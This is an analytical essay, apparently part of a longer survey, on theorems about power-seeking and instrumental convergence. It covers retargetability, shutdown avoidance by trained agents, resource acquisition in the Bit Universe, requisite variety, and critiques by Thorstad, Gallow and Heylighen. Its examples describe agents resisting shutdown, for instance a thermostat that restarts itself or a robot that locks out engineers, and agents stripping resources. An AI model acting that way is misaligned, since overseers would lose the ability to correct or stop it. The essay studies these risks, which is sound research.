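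An agent can also learn what each action leads to by occasionally acting at random, at times it cannot predict. Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where the agent learns the wrong lesson this way. An applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft may have no bad consequences for the applicant, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may not think such a rare event worth punishing. But the interviewer would never hire an applicant whose program steals routinely. The interviewer's access to the code breaks the second condition for an exact boundary, because the applicant's memory affects the world other than through its actions. Changing one action therefore has different consequences from changing the program, as in the table.

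People who write down decision problems avoid all of this because they stand outside the problem and can put in one agent, see how it does, and then try another. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already divides the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, and they consider making that division most of the task. People choose the ten-dollar bill without difficulty, even when they know in advance that they will, so Demski and Garrabrant do not conclude that alternatives are simply made up. They say they do not yet understand how people make such choices.

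## Retargetability and what survives without full observability

The update rule leaves out alternatives, but an engineer can supply them by writing a different program into the robot's memory before it starts. Turner and Tadepalli based a general theorem on settings of this kind, and it covers agents that see only part of the world and agents that choose badly. Full observability and optimality are the most visible differences between an MDP and a real valley, but other differences are more fundamental.

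### Three boxes

A robot takes one of three boxes. The set *A* contains only box 1, and the larger set *B* contains boxes 2 and 3. A *parameter* θ ranks the boxes, and a *decision rule* turns θ into a choice. *p*(*X* | θ) is the probability that the rule picks a box in *X*.

Suppose the rule takes whichever box θ ranks first. Two of the six rankings put box 1 first, and the other four put box 2 or box 3 first. Swapping box 1 with box 2 turns the ranking 1-2-3 into 2-1-3, and swapping box 1 with box 3 turns it into 3-2-1. The same swaps turn 1-3-2 into 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Each ranking that favours *A* therefore has two counterparts of its own that favour *B*.

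The theorem generalizes this. Let Θ be the set of parameters the rule could have. The rule is *n-retargetable* from *A* to *B* if, for the shuffled versions of any parameter, there are *n* shuffles φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>*n*</sub> that meet three conditions whenever the rule favours *A* under θ:

1. The rule favours *B* under each φ<sub>*i*</sub>θ.
2. Each φ<sub>*i*</sub>θ belongs to Θ.
3. Two different shuffles never produce the same parameter, even from different starting parameters.

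If these conditions hold, then within every orbit

$$\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta : p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\}.$$

The proof uses the same counting as the box example. Each of the *n* shuffles maps the parameters that favour *A* to equally many that favour *B*, and the third condition ensures that the resulting *n* sets don't overlap.

Nothing in the argument requires the robot to want the box it takes.

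| Rule | Rankings that favour box 1 | Rankings that favour boxes 2 and 3 | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the top-ranked box | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| take the bottom-ranked box | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| take the first, second or third with probability 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| pick one of the top two at random | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| pick any box at random | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| always take box 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule ignores its parameter, so no shuffle can make it choose another box. Turner and Tadepalli call such a rule stubborn. They prove that a rule has the tendency if it depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, and the swaps leave the complete set of options unchanged. This covers agents that minimize utility, settle for anything above a threshold, or take the best of a few random options.

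### A camera and some fog

The theorem doesn't refer to states or observations, so the outcomes can be anything the parameter ranks, including sequences of camera images. Suppose the robot first decides whether to switch itself off. If it stays on, it turns a lamp on or off at each of ten further steps and sees the result. If it switches off, the camera feed stays blank. How strongly the shuffles favour staying on depends on what the utility function ranks.

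| What the utility function ranks | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Shuffles that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole sequence of images | 1 | 1,024 | 1024/1025 |
| the last image | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| the images together with the robot's commands | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

In the third row, the model lets the robot keep issuing commands while it is off, as ofer's action logger did. Turner found the same ordering in a similar case with a webcam and a screen of pixels. The tendency can be stronger for an agent whose preferences depend on everything it has observed than for one whose reward depends on states.

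Seeing less can still change the result, because it changes what the robot can bring about. Suppose fog hides the labels on boxes 2 and 3, so that a robot reaching for one of them has a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of getting the other. It can still take box 1 with certainty. Let the boxes be worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, and let the robot choose the highest expected value. If box 1 is worth 9, taking it is better than reaching for the 10, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Box 1 is then the best choice in four of the six possible orders. If the values are 10, 1 and 0, reaching for box 2 or 3 is best in four of the six. Without fog, box 2 or 3 is the best choice in four of the six orders for both sets of values.

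This is consistent with the theorem, because relabelling boxes can't turn the certainty of one box into a 70–30 gamble, so *B* no longer contains a copy of *A*. The theorem doesn't assume full observability, but an agent's ignorance can still remove the symmetry the theorem requires. Turner and Tadepalli add that they do not see how to apply the theorem to partially observable decision processes with infinitely many states.

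### Leaving the first room

What the parameter ranks also matters. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If every action except down leads to death, a player following a rule that takes the top-ranked *action* dies under four fifths of the shuffles. A rule that ranks the *screens* the player could see 1,000 steps later tends to choose down, because a living player can reach many more screens.

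A learning algorithm is also a decision rule, with the reward function as its parameter and the trained policy's behaviour as its output. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, does not learn to leave the first room under any reward function of the kind considered here, so changing the reward cannot retarget it from staying to leaving. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and the reward depends on the items the player holds at the end, with a different positive value for each type. The first room contains a key, and a later room contains a sword. If training produces a policy that stays for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values makes the player leave to get the sword.

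Turner and Tadepalli speculate from such cases that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since much of their usefulness comes from being able to learn many tasks. This is plausible for outcomes that an algorithm previously could not reach, but a gain in capability need not increase retargetability across the outcomes that matter for safety. An algorithm could become much better at reaching distant rooms and also much harder to train towards harmful outcomes.

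### Goals that fit the training data

The goal an agent learns may differ from the reward function used to train it, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, shuffle possible learned goals instead. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in its training states are optimal.

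One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin lay at the end of every training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training. In a test level with the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the theorem described earlier, an agent in a new state chooses between shutdown and moving on to other unfamiliar states. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can follow a policy that keeps returning to them. Let *V* be the expected discounted number of visits to such a state *s*, counting from the first step after the choice. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, so if shutdown is optimal,

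$$r(\text{off})\;\ge\;V\cdot r(s).$$

If *V* is greater than 1, swapping the two rewards makes it better to stay on. For a state that the agent first reaches at step *t* and then never leaves, *V* = γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>/(1 − γ). This exceeds 1 for every such state reached within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, and within 459 steps at γ = 0.99. If *n* recurrent states qualify, the retargetability theorem gives a majority of at least *n*/(*n* + 1) for avoiding shutdown. As the agent becomes more patient, more states qualify and the bound rises.

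Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training is equally likely to select any goal in the compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new state back to any training state.

When shutdown gives its reward only once, the sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent prefers it. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 chooses between shutdown and two rooms where it can stay forever. If the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the three options, shutdown is never best, because it gives at most 3 once, while the better room gives at least 2 at every step. If the rewards are −1, −2 and −3, shutdown is best in all six possible assignments, because it gives −3 at worst, and only once, while either room gives −1 or worse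 at every step. In the 2021 model, an agent that is off keeps collecting the reward of the off state, so an agent that maximizes average reward prefers shutdown in two of the six assignments, whether the rewards are positive or negative.

The proof also needs the swapped goals to stay compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar rule out a route from the new state to the training states, but a route from the training states to the new state can also make a swapped goal incompatible. Suppose a robot could have walked to a distant shed during training but never did. A goal that places a huge reward on the shed makes the robot's training behaviour suboptimal, so that goal is not in the compatible set. This problem does not arise if the training levels and the new level are completely separate.

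Turner objects most strongly to the assumption that the agent's goal is drawn evenly from all the goals compatible with its training. He points to an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. In new mazes it tended to head for that corner, but sometimes went for cheese elsewhere. Very few of the reward functions that fit its training would produce this behavior, since most of them assign arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar mazes. Krakovna replied that the theorem is meant to predict only a tendency to seek power. But the prediction about shutdown relies on the same assumption, so evidence against the assumption weakens that prediction too.

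### What ignorance about goals allows one to predict

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees instead of MDPs. An agent passes through a finite sequence of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. Each strategy yields a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility.

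To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The distribution must treat all shuffles of a utility function alike, give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and give none to complete indifference. He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. If one position offers more power than another, the random agent is

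- at least as likely to choose it (*weak* convergence),
- more likely to choose it (*strict* convergence), or
- certain to choose it, apart from cases with probability zero (*absolute* convergence).

The claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Whether it holds depends on the definition of "more power", and Tarsney compares four.

| A position offers more power if its lotteries … | Strongest convergence |
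|---|---|
| include all those of the other position, and more | strict |
| extend beyond those of the other position in every direction | absolute |
| include all those of the other position after a relabelling of outcomes, and more | weak |
| extend beyond those of the other position in every direction after a relabelling | strict |

Consider a robot that can either take box 2 or keep a choice between boxes 2 and 3. Keeping the choice never leaves it worse off. If its utilities for the two boxes are independent and uniform, then half the time it values box 3 more and strictly prefers to keep the choice. Otherwise it is indifferent and breaks the tie at random, so it keeps the choice with probability 3/4 overall.

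Agents with different goals can all prefer better equipment. Suppose there are three boxes, and a robot arm delivers the one its owner wants with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. A second arm delivers the wanted box with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three boxes prefers the second arm.

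The third definition is closest to the "copies" in the 2021 theorem, and Tarsney's example shows why it gives only weak convergence. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers more power by this definition. But the extra lottery only helps agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to go either way.

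He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still support these predictions. Suppose there are three boxes. In one position, the agent can exclude a box and receive one of the other two at random. In the other, it can raise one box's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

| Agent's utilities | Excluding a box | Favouring a box |
|---|---|---|
| one bad box: 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
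| one good box: 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst box, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. If nearly all the probability is on one type, the random agent nearly always makes that type's choice. Symmetry alone doesn't determine which type is more common. The two sets of values in the fog example differed in the same way. Given a distribution over rewards, POWER can rank every state in an MDP, but Turner and colleagues' counterexample shows that agents may still tend to choose the state with less POWER.

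The theory becomes more informative when the agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If the agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst 0, an agent that expects 0.5 without seeking power would accept up to a 50 percent risk of the worst outcome for a chance at absolute power, while one that expects 0.95 would accept no more than 5 percent. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world with many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to get it would require significant sacrifices.

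This is a reasonable place to locate the danger. The argument explains why agents that can already take near-absolute power would have a motive to do so, but it doesn't explain how they would gain that ability, which is the difficult part.

Tarsney's agents are also certain that their utilities will never change and that they will keep maximizing expected utility at every later choice. His trees therefore exclude a magnet that rewrites the robot's program. He treats an agent's death as a position with only one available lottery, and assumes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. This is also an idealization, because even an idle robot drains its battery and takes up space.

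### A setting from outside or a flipped bit inside

Turner took the idea of retargetability from *The ground of optimization*, but required only a change to a single parameter of whatever selects the policy, rather than a microscopic change to the system. Flint perturbs part of the joint state of a running system, while Turner and Tadepalli's theorem varies an input to the decision rule and counts every allowed shuffle of that input once.

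Turner and Tadepalli explicitly attribute retargetability to the process that produces a policy, and power-seeking to the policy itself. This distinction matters for an agent that protects its goal. The robot with three copies of its program repairs any copy that differs from the other two, so no single flipped bit will give it a new target while it is running, and it scores low on Flint's measure of retargetability. But an engineer who writes all three copies before it starts can give it any target, so it is fully retargetable in the theorem's sense. A training process could likewise be easy to steer and produce agents that nobody can steer afterwards.

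Counting every shuffle once also affects the result. Suppose a three-bit register sets which box the robot takes. The code 001 means box 2, 010 means box 3, and the other six codes mean box 1. Changing the target takes at most three bit flips, so the robot is easy to retarget in Flint's sense. If one random bit flips every night, all eight codes occur equally often in the long run, and the robot takes box 1 on three quarters of the days, compared with only a third of the time under the shuffled rankings.

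When the parameter is the code, the theorem's conditions fail because no shuffle of the codes can send six codes to two. The theorem therefore makes no false prediction here. Its conditions do hold if the parameter is a ranking that an engineer translates into a code. Both descriptions of the robot are accurate, but the first is about what random damage would do, and the second is about what an engineer with a random ranking would get.

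This suggests a version of the theorem for a physical system. If the valley and the boxes are fixed and only the robot's memory varies, the memory states can be sorted by where the system ends up. If every memory state that leads to *A* has *n* counterparts that lead to *B*, shared with no other such state, then the basin of *B* contains at least *n* times as many memory states as the basin of *A*. This comparison of basin sizes replaces the claim about "most goals". The result does not require an agent that evaluates its options, but someone must still decide which part of the state counts as memory. The larger basin is more likely to contain the starting state only if whatever sets the memory is not strongly biased toward the smaller one.

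### Is a safe agent merely lucky?

Thorstad's objection about shuffled values rests on this gap between counting and likelihood. He suggests that the most natural way to connect the two is to say that an agent willing to be shut down is lucky, because slightly different design or training could easily have given it other values. He denies that this follows, just as he denies that he could easily have become a robber.

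In an earlier version of his argument, Thorstad objects that the theorems do not account for designers' choices. He argues that people want to know what will happen given the choices engineers make, while the count describes what would happen if nobody exercised judgement.

The three-bit register example supports him. All the shuffles of the boxes exist whatever the codes mean, but they do not determine how often the robot takes box 1. If an engineer stored the register on a chip that almost never fails, the number of unwanted targets would stay the same, but the chance of reaching one would fall nearly to zero.

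The best reply treats the theorem as a measure of how strongly the selection of goals must be biased towards *A*. If *n* times as many parameters favour *B*, a process must weight each parameter that favours *A* by *n* to one to make the two sets equally likely. For the robot that values its whole sequence of images, the ratio is 1,024 to one. Designers therefore can't rely on getting an agent that accepts shutdown if they choose its goal without considering shutdown.

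But a large *n* is weak evidence that designers will fail. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>40</sup> strings of ten words, nearly all gibberish, yet language models write grammatical sentences. Training routinely overcomes ratios far greater than any in this section. Thorstad can add that capable systems learn a good deal about morality, so their values are unlikely to resemble a random shuffle.

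The theorems are easier to defend for situations that training never covered. Krakovna and Kramar's even draw is one model of those situations, but the maze agent is evidence against it, because what that agent had learned carried over in an orderly way. The CoinRun agent also carried over a simple pattern from its training, but not the intended one, and it ran past the coin. The count therefore carries some weight if training settles an agent's goals by regularities unrelated to shutdown, since more of the resulting goals may then favour staying on. It carries much less if training covered shutdown directly and the lesson carries over, and the theorem cannot be used to decide which case applies.

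### Outcomes apart from the rule

With full observability and optimality gone, these assumptions remain:

1. Some parameter affects what the system does, and the rule does not favour the smaller set whatever its parameter.
2. The allowed parameters include the necessary shuffles.
3. For rules based on expected utility, the larger set contains copies of the smaller one.
4. Anyone who reads the count as a probability must also assume that the shuffles are about equally likely.
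5. There is a list of outcomes that does not depend on the decision rule.

The last of these is the hardest to satisfy in a closed system. The three boxes are there whatever the robot's memory contains, so it makes sense to change the ranking and ask which box the robot takes. In the joint description, the final state also includes the memory. If the memory just names the box to take and never changes, the robot can start in the joint state "box 2, memory names box 1", but it can never finish there, because it takes box 2 only if its memory names box 2. A shuffle can rank that state first, but no choice of memory will make the robot finish in it. Three boxes and three possible memories give nine combinations, and the robot can finish in only three of them, each from a different memory.

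An analyst can recover the original count by leaving the memory out of the outcomes, much as Flint's target sets fix the position of the ball and leave other coordinates open. But this also removes goals about the robot's own program from the list. To find out whether most goals favour protecting that program, the analyst has to put the memory back into the outcomes, which makes it both the parameter that the theorem shuffles and part of the outcome.

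## Whether robust convergence implies gathering resources and resisting shutdown

An analyst can map a system's basin of attraction without listing its goals or actions. If the analyst could also tell from the map whether the system would gather resources and resist being switched off, nobody would have to settle where the agent ends and the environment begins. But no system recovers from every perturbation. Robust convergence means that a system reaches its target despite a particular class of perturbations, which may not include someone trying to stop it.

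### The off switch as a perturbation

Pressing an off switch changes the state *x*, just as kicking a ball does. Suppose two thermostats each keep a room at 20° while it is 5° outside. Both bring the room back to 20° after someone opens a window or guests warm it up. When someone presses the off switch, the first thermostat stays off and the room cools to 5°, while the second turns itself back on after an hour. The switched-off states therefore lie outside the first system's basin and inside the second's.

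The two thermostats behave identically as long as nobody touches the switch. Both recover from open windows and guests, but only one recovers from being switched off, so the first kind of recovery doesn't imply the second. If we add the premise that the switched-off states lie in the basin, recovery from shutdown follows, but only because that is what the premise means.

Even with that premise, the system still reaches its target, but the machine may stay off. Suppose a robot is pushing a ball to the bottom of a valley with no long grass to stop it. If someone switches the robot off, the ball rolls down anyway.

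| System | After someone switches it off | Switched-off states in the basin |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and ball, smooth valley | the ball rolls to the bottom, and the robot stays off | all |
| Robot and ball, long grass | the ball stays where it is | those with the ball already at the bottom |
| Thermostat with an ordinary switch | the room cools | none |
| Thermostat that restarts itself | the room warms up again | all |

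A thermostat works by *negative feedback*, which means it measures a deviation and acts against it. Busseniers and colleagues point out that negative feedback can react only after a disturbance. The off switch disables the part that would react, so to get around the switch, a system needs either a part that the switch doesn't reach, such as the second thermostat's timer, or *feedforward control*, which means acting before a disturbance takes effect, as a robot does if it locks the door when it sees an engineer coming. A thermostat can cope with any weather without having either of these.

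The MDP result on shutdown comes from comparing many goals and assuming that the agent takes the best action for whichever goal it has. It doesn't require the agent to recover from being switched off. For example, the thermostat can be treated as an agent that either holds the room at 18°, 19°, 20° or 21°, or switches off permanently and leaves it at 5°. If the five endings have different rewards, staying on is average-optimal for four fifths of the ways of assigning those rewards to the endings. The actual thermostat has a single set point, 20°, which staying on would serve better, but it does nothing about the switch because none of its actions affect the switch.

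Robustness can make a system easier to control. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ross Ashby describes a regulator that receives disturbances from one source and a target from a controller. If the regulator cancels every disturbance, the outcome is always the one the controller chose. A thermostat that compensates well for cold nights also follows its dial well, and the dial could include an "off" setting. The system's design determines whether an operator's action is a disturbance to cancel or an instruction to follow.

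### A forest and a bridge

Turner and colleagues left their claim about resources as a conjecture. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved theorems about resources in a different model, which also relies on an agent boundary.

Their universe consists of separate *regions*. Each region has its own state, and at every step the agent takes one action in each region. The agent also has a set of resources, *R*<sup>*t*</sup> at step *t*, and assigns a part *R*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*t*</sup> of it to each region *i*. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions are possible there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Writing *N*<sub>*i*</sub> for whatever comes back from region *i*, the agent's next set of resources is

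$$R^{t+1}=\Big(R^t\setminus\bigcup_i R_i^t\Big)\ \cup\ \bigcup_i N_i.$$

The first part is what the agent held back, and the second is what came back from the regions. One region can affect another only through this shared pool. A resource can be a material or something like a machine, which certain actions require and return undamaged.

The agent's utility depends only on the final state and is a sum of one term per region. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same whatever state the region is in. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns everything it uses at every step and produces something new in at least one step. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of an activity that returns the resources it uses, but building panels uses energy that they return only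 later. They fit the definition only if the modeller treats building the panels and collecting the energy as a single step.

Suppose an agent has one unit of fuel and wants to repair a bridge. The repair is worth 10 to the agent and takes two units. The agent is indifferent to a forest, where it can use one unit to get three.

| Step | In the forest | At the bridge | Fuel afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
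| start | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | spend 1, get 3 back | nothing | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | nothing | spend 2 on the repair | 1 | 10 |

The agent can't get enough resources for the repair without harvesting the forest, so every optimal strategy harvests it. This is an instance of the paper's second theorem. If a "cheap lunch" in a region the agent is indifferent to gives it the resources to achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then all optimal strategies take new resources from that region. Here the net gain is two units, exactly what the repair requires.

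If the agent starts with two units, it can repair the bridge at once. The first theorem then guarantees only that some optimal strategy harvests the forest, though another optimal strategy leaves it alone. The third theorem covers agents that are not indifferent. If the intact forest is worth 4 to the agent, harvesting it loses 4 and gains 10, so the agent still harvests. If the forest is worth 12, the agent leaves the bridge broken.

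Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent takes something from the region at least once. This is weaker than their claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". In the example, the agent stops after one harvest because it has nothing else to spend fuel on.

The result about stripping whole regions comes from their Bit Universe, the model of bits and energy that Thorstad discusses. The agent gains utility from each 1, weighted by region, and can burn either a 0 or a 1 for energy. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and the other regions hold at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every best strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. The agent also alters regions it values. If such a region has two 0s, the agent burns one and uses the energy to turn the other into a 1. Its utility keeps rising with each extra 1, so it has a use for almost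 every unit of energy.

The model also makes harvesting unusually easy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that richer supplies elsewhere, such as sunlight in the asteroid belt, would not protect the Earth, because an agent could use both. They cite an estimate that an average square metre of land holds about 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy in its biomass. Their argument works if the agent can act everywhere at once, as it does in the model. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) describes an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to stop for resources, because stopping would delay the milk. MIRI's summary of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper adds the condition that the resources must be worth more than it takes to extract them. The model can count a delay against harvesting only if the modeller treats time as a resource.

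Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the agent "would ideally be modeled continuously with the environment". In their model, the agent is not in any region, so it can strip every region without damaging itself, and no region can run out of the materials the agent is made of. They can represent the agent's death by stipulating that once certain regions reach certain states, none of its available actions has any effect. They call such stipulations "somewhat ad hoc" and suggest Orseau and Ring's embedded agents as a starting point for a better model.

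Part of the result holds without a boundary between agent and environment. Suppose a physical system begins with one unit of fuel, repairing the bridge takes two, and the forest is the only other source. If the system reliably ends up with a repaired bridge, it must have taken fuel from the forest. This argument requires no utility function or list of alternative actions, but it shows only that the system must take at least one more unit of fuel.

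### The energy that a target needs

The same reasoning applies to any target that takes energy to maintain. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside. Keeping it at 20° when it is 5° outside takes 1,500 watts. If the class of perturbations includes nights at −10°, the heater must be able to deliver 3,000 watts. If it includes eight-hour power cuts at 5°, the system also needs a battery that holds 12 kilowatt-hours. Busseniers and colleagues call this use of reserves *buffering*.

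Each of these figures is a minimum, and exceeding it can do harm. Running the heater at 3,000 watts whenever possible would bring the room to 35° on a 5° day. The thermostat keeps the room at its target by leaving most of the available energy unused. A larger battery wouldn't disturb the temperature, but holding 20° doesn't require one.

Unlimited growth can even prevent convergence. Busseniers and colleagues discuss networks of chemical reactions in which a catalyst speeds up its own production. The catalyst forms faster and faster until it has used up the molecules it is made from, and the cycle stops. To persist, such a network needs something that limits the growth or an outside source of those molecules that never runs out.

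Some targets can be reached without a supply of energy. For example, a ball displaced in a smooth valley returns to the bottom and gives off energy on the way. The energy argument therefore covers only targets far from equilibrium, which are the only ones Heylighen counts as goals.

A system can also need energy without acting to secure it. The thermostat needs 1,500 watts, which the power company delivers. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes this point about AI systems, whose electricity comes from the equipment and staff of a data centre. He argues that if the supply failed, the AI would stop without trying to restore it. This is plausible for a chatbot that only answers prompts, but less certain for an AI agent assigned to keep a service running, since restoring the power might be part of its task.

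### Eight disturbances and two responses

A system also needs enough different responses. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome. Ashby first assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same.

Suppose a passer-by leaves the ball on one side of a long valley full of grass, anywhere from 0 to 7 positions from the bottom. The robot can either leave the ball alone or move it four positions towards the bottom. If the robot moves a ball that starts at 1, the ball passes the bottom and ends at 3 on the other side, written −3.

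| Ball left at | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Move it four positions | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Better response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Four outcomes remain, and no other table with two responses could do better under Ashby's assumption. Each response produces a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so two responses produce it for at most two. Eight disturbances therefore lead to at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby calls this the *law of requisite variety*. If *V* stands for the logarithm of the number of disturbances (*D*), responses (*R*) or outcomes (*E*), then

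$$V_E\ \ge\ V_D-V_R.$$

In bits, the example gives 3 − 1 = 2. The robot needs at least eight responses to bring the ball to 0 every time. A ninth response doesn't help, because with eight the robot already reaches a single outcome.

If a response produces the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the bound drops by a further log *k*. In a smooth valley, the ball rolls to 0 from all eight positions while the robot does nothing, so *k* is 8 and the robot needs no variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment by making random movements more or less often. A robot also needs fewer actions to choose from each turn if it has more turns. If it can only wait or push the ball one position, it can still reach 0 from anywhere in seven turns, because it can push zero to seven times, giving it eight different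 responses.

A system may also need far less capacity than it already has. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each able to carry twenty bits per second. It faces ten independent dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. Identifying which dangers are present takes ten bits per second, and the nerve can carry 2,000.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argues that the principle of requisite variety is a limited tautology and not a generally applicable law. Ashby says it concerns the possible arrangements of a table and "owes nothing to experiment". A tautology can still give a lower limit, as long as someone checks that the real disturbances and responses fit the table.

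Principia Cybernetica Web goes further and recommends always trying to maximize a system's internal variety, since the system could face an unlimited variety of disturbances. This is advice to designers. The inequality implies that a system facing more disturbances than it can handle will have imperfect control, not that it will acquire more responses.

### Keeping options open is not staying alive

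Gallow examines instrumental convergence for a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. The values she assigns to possible worlds are drawn independently, with the same average. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off actions. If the draws follow a normal distribution, the chance that she is exactly indifferent between the possible states of a forest is zero. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem is therefore the relevant one for her, and it applies only if her gain from harvesting the forest outweighs how much she cares about its state.

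Sequences of choices do produce a bias. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes one after another and the game ends when she takes one. One of her ten plans is to take the first prize, so she will probably wait. Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later, much as in the results of Turner and colleagues.

He then shows that this bias can work against survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin by playing. If all the plans are equally likely, she plays the first round with probability 10/11, even though her chance of surviving all ten rounds would be only 16 percent.

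The example works only if Sia values each way of surviving separately. If she cares only about whether she ends up alive, half of the possible desires favour the safe option and half favour playing to the end. The action log that ofer added to an MDP similarly split one outcome into many. Gallow's example still shows that one can't infer self-preservation from a preference for open options without first saying which outcomes the agent distinguishes.

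Gathering power raises the same difficulty. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow identified two opposing biases. More plans involve seeking power, since power leads to further choices. But those plans leave more to chance, and Sia tends to prefer actions with predictable results. He did not know which bias was stronger. Removing people would be especially uncertain, because the result depends on how they respond.

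Gallow does find support for one item on Bostrom's list. In many simple decisions, Sia is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Gallow argues for this by comparing what Sia would choose later with and without the change, which requires alternatives that a basin of attraction does not include.

### Some power and catastrophic power

Thorstad argues that even if a system takes in resources, the case for an existential threat needs a further claim about how much it would take. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. An argument that agents will pursue power to some degree doesn't establish that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. The thermostat's 1,500 watts, for example, are far from catastrophic.

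Thorstad makes the same complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares. He argues that moving resources between regions is ordinary and often right, and that the question is whether an agent would take enough to disempower humanity. He adds that designers choose each region's weight. If they give the human region a large weight in the Bit Universe, the agent will bring resources into it.

That reply only partly succeeds. A large weight stops the agent from burning the region for use elsewhere, but the agent will still turn every 0 it can into a 1, whatever arrangement the inhabitants prefer. Growing opportunities can also outweigh a fixed amount of concern. An agent that values the intact forest at 12 spares it when there is one bridge worth 10. If there are ten such bridges and each takes one harvest to build, the agent gives up 12 to gain 100. To protect the forest at any scale, the designer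 needs a limit on the total value of bridges or a rule against harvesting.

Thorstad suggests several remedies of this kind. One is to have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic and multiply the action's utility by that probability. An action worth 100 with a probability of 0.05 would then count as 5, less than a harmless action worth 10. But the rule fails when utilities are negative. A catastrophic action worth −100 would also be multiplied by 0.05 and count as −5, so the agent would prefer it to a harmless action worth −10. Subtracting a penalty instead would easily fix this, but the flaw suggests that these remedies need more care than Thorstad allows.

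### An agent with many goals

Heylighen objects that the usual scenarios imagine an agent as a "unitary optimizer", whose one overriding goal determines everything else it pursues. Organisms instead have many mechanisms that each rule out some kinds of action, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these mechanisms *vicarious selectors*, because they reject an action before natural selection can eliminate the animal that takes it. They often conflict, as when a hungry person eats freely and later remembers wanting to lose weight. Heylighen argues that such conflicts keep any one aim from being pursued to extremes.

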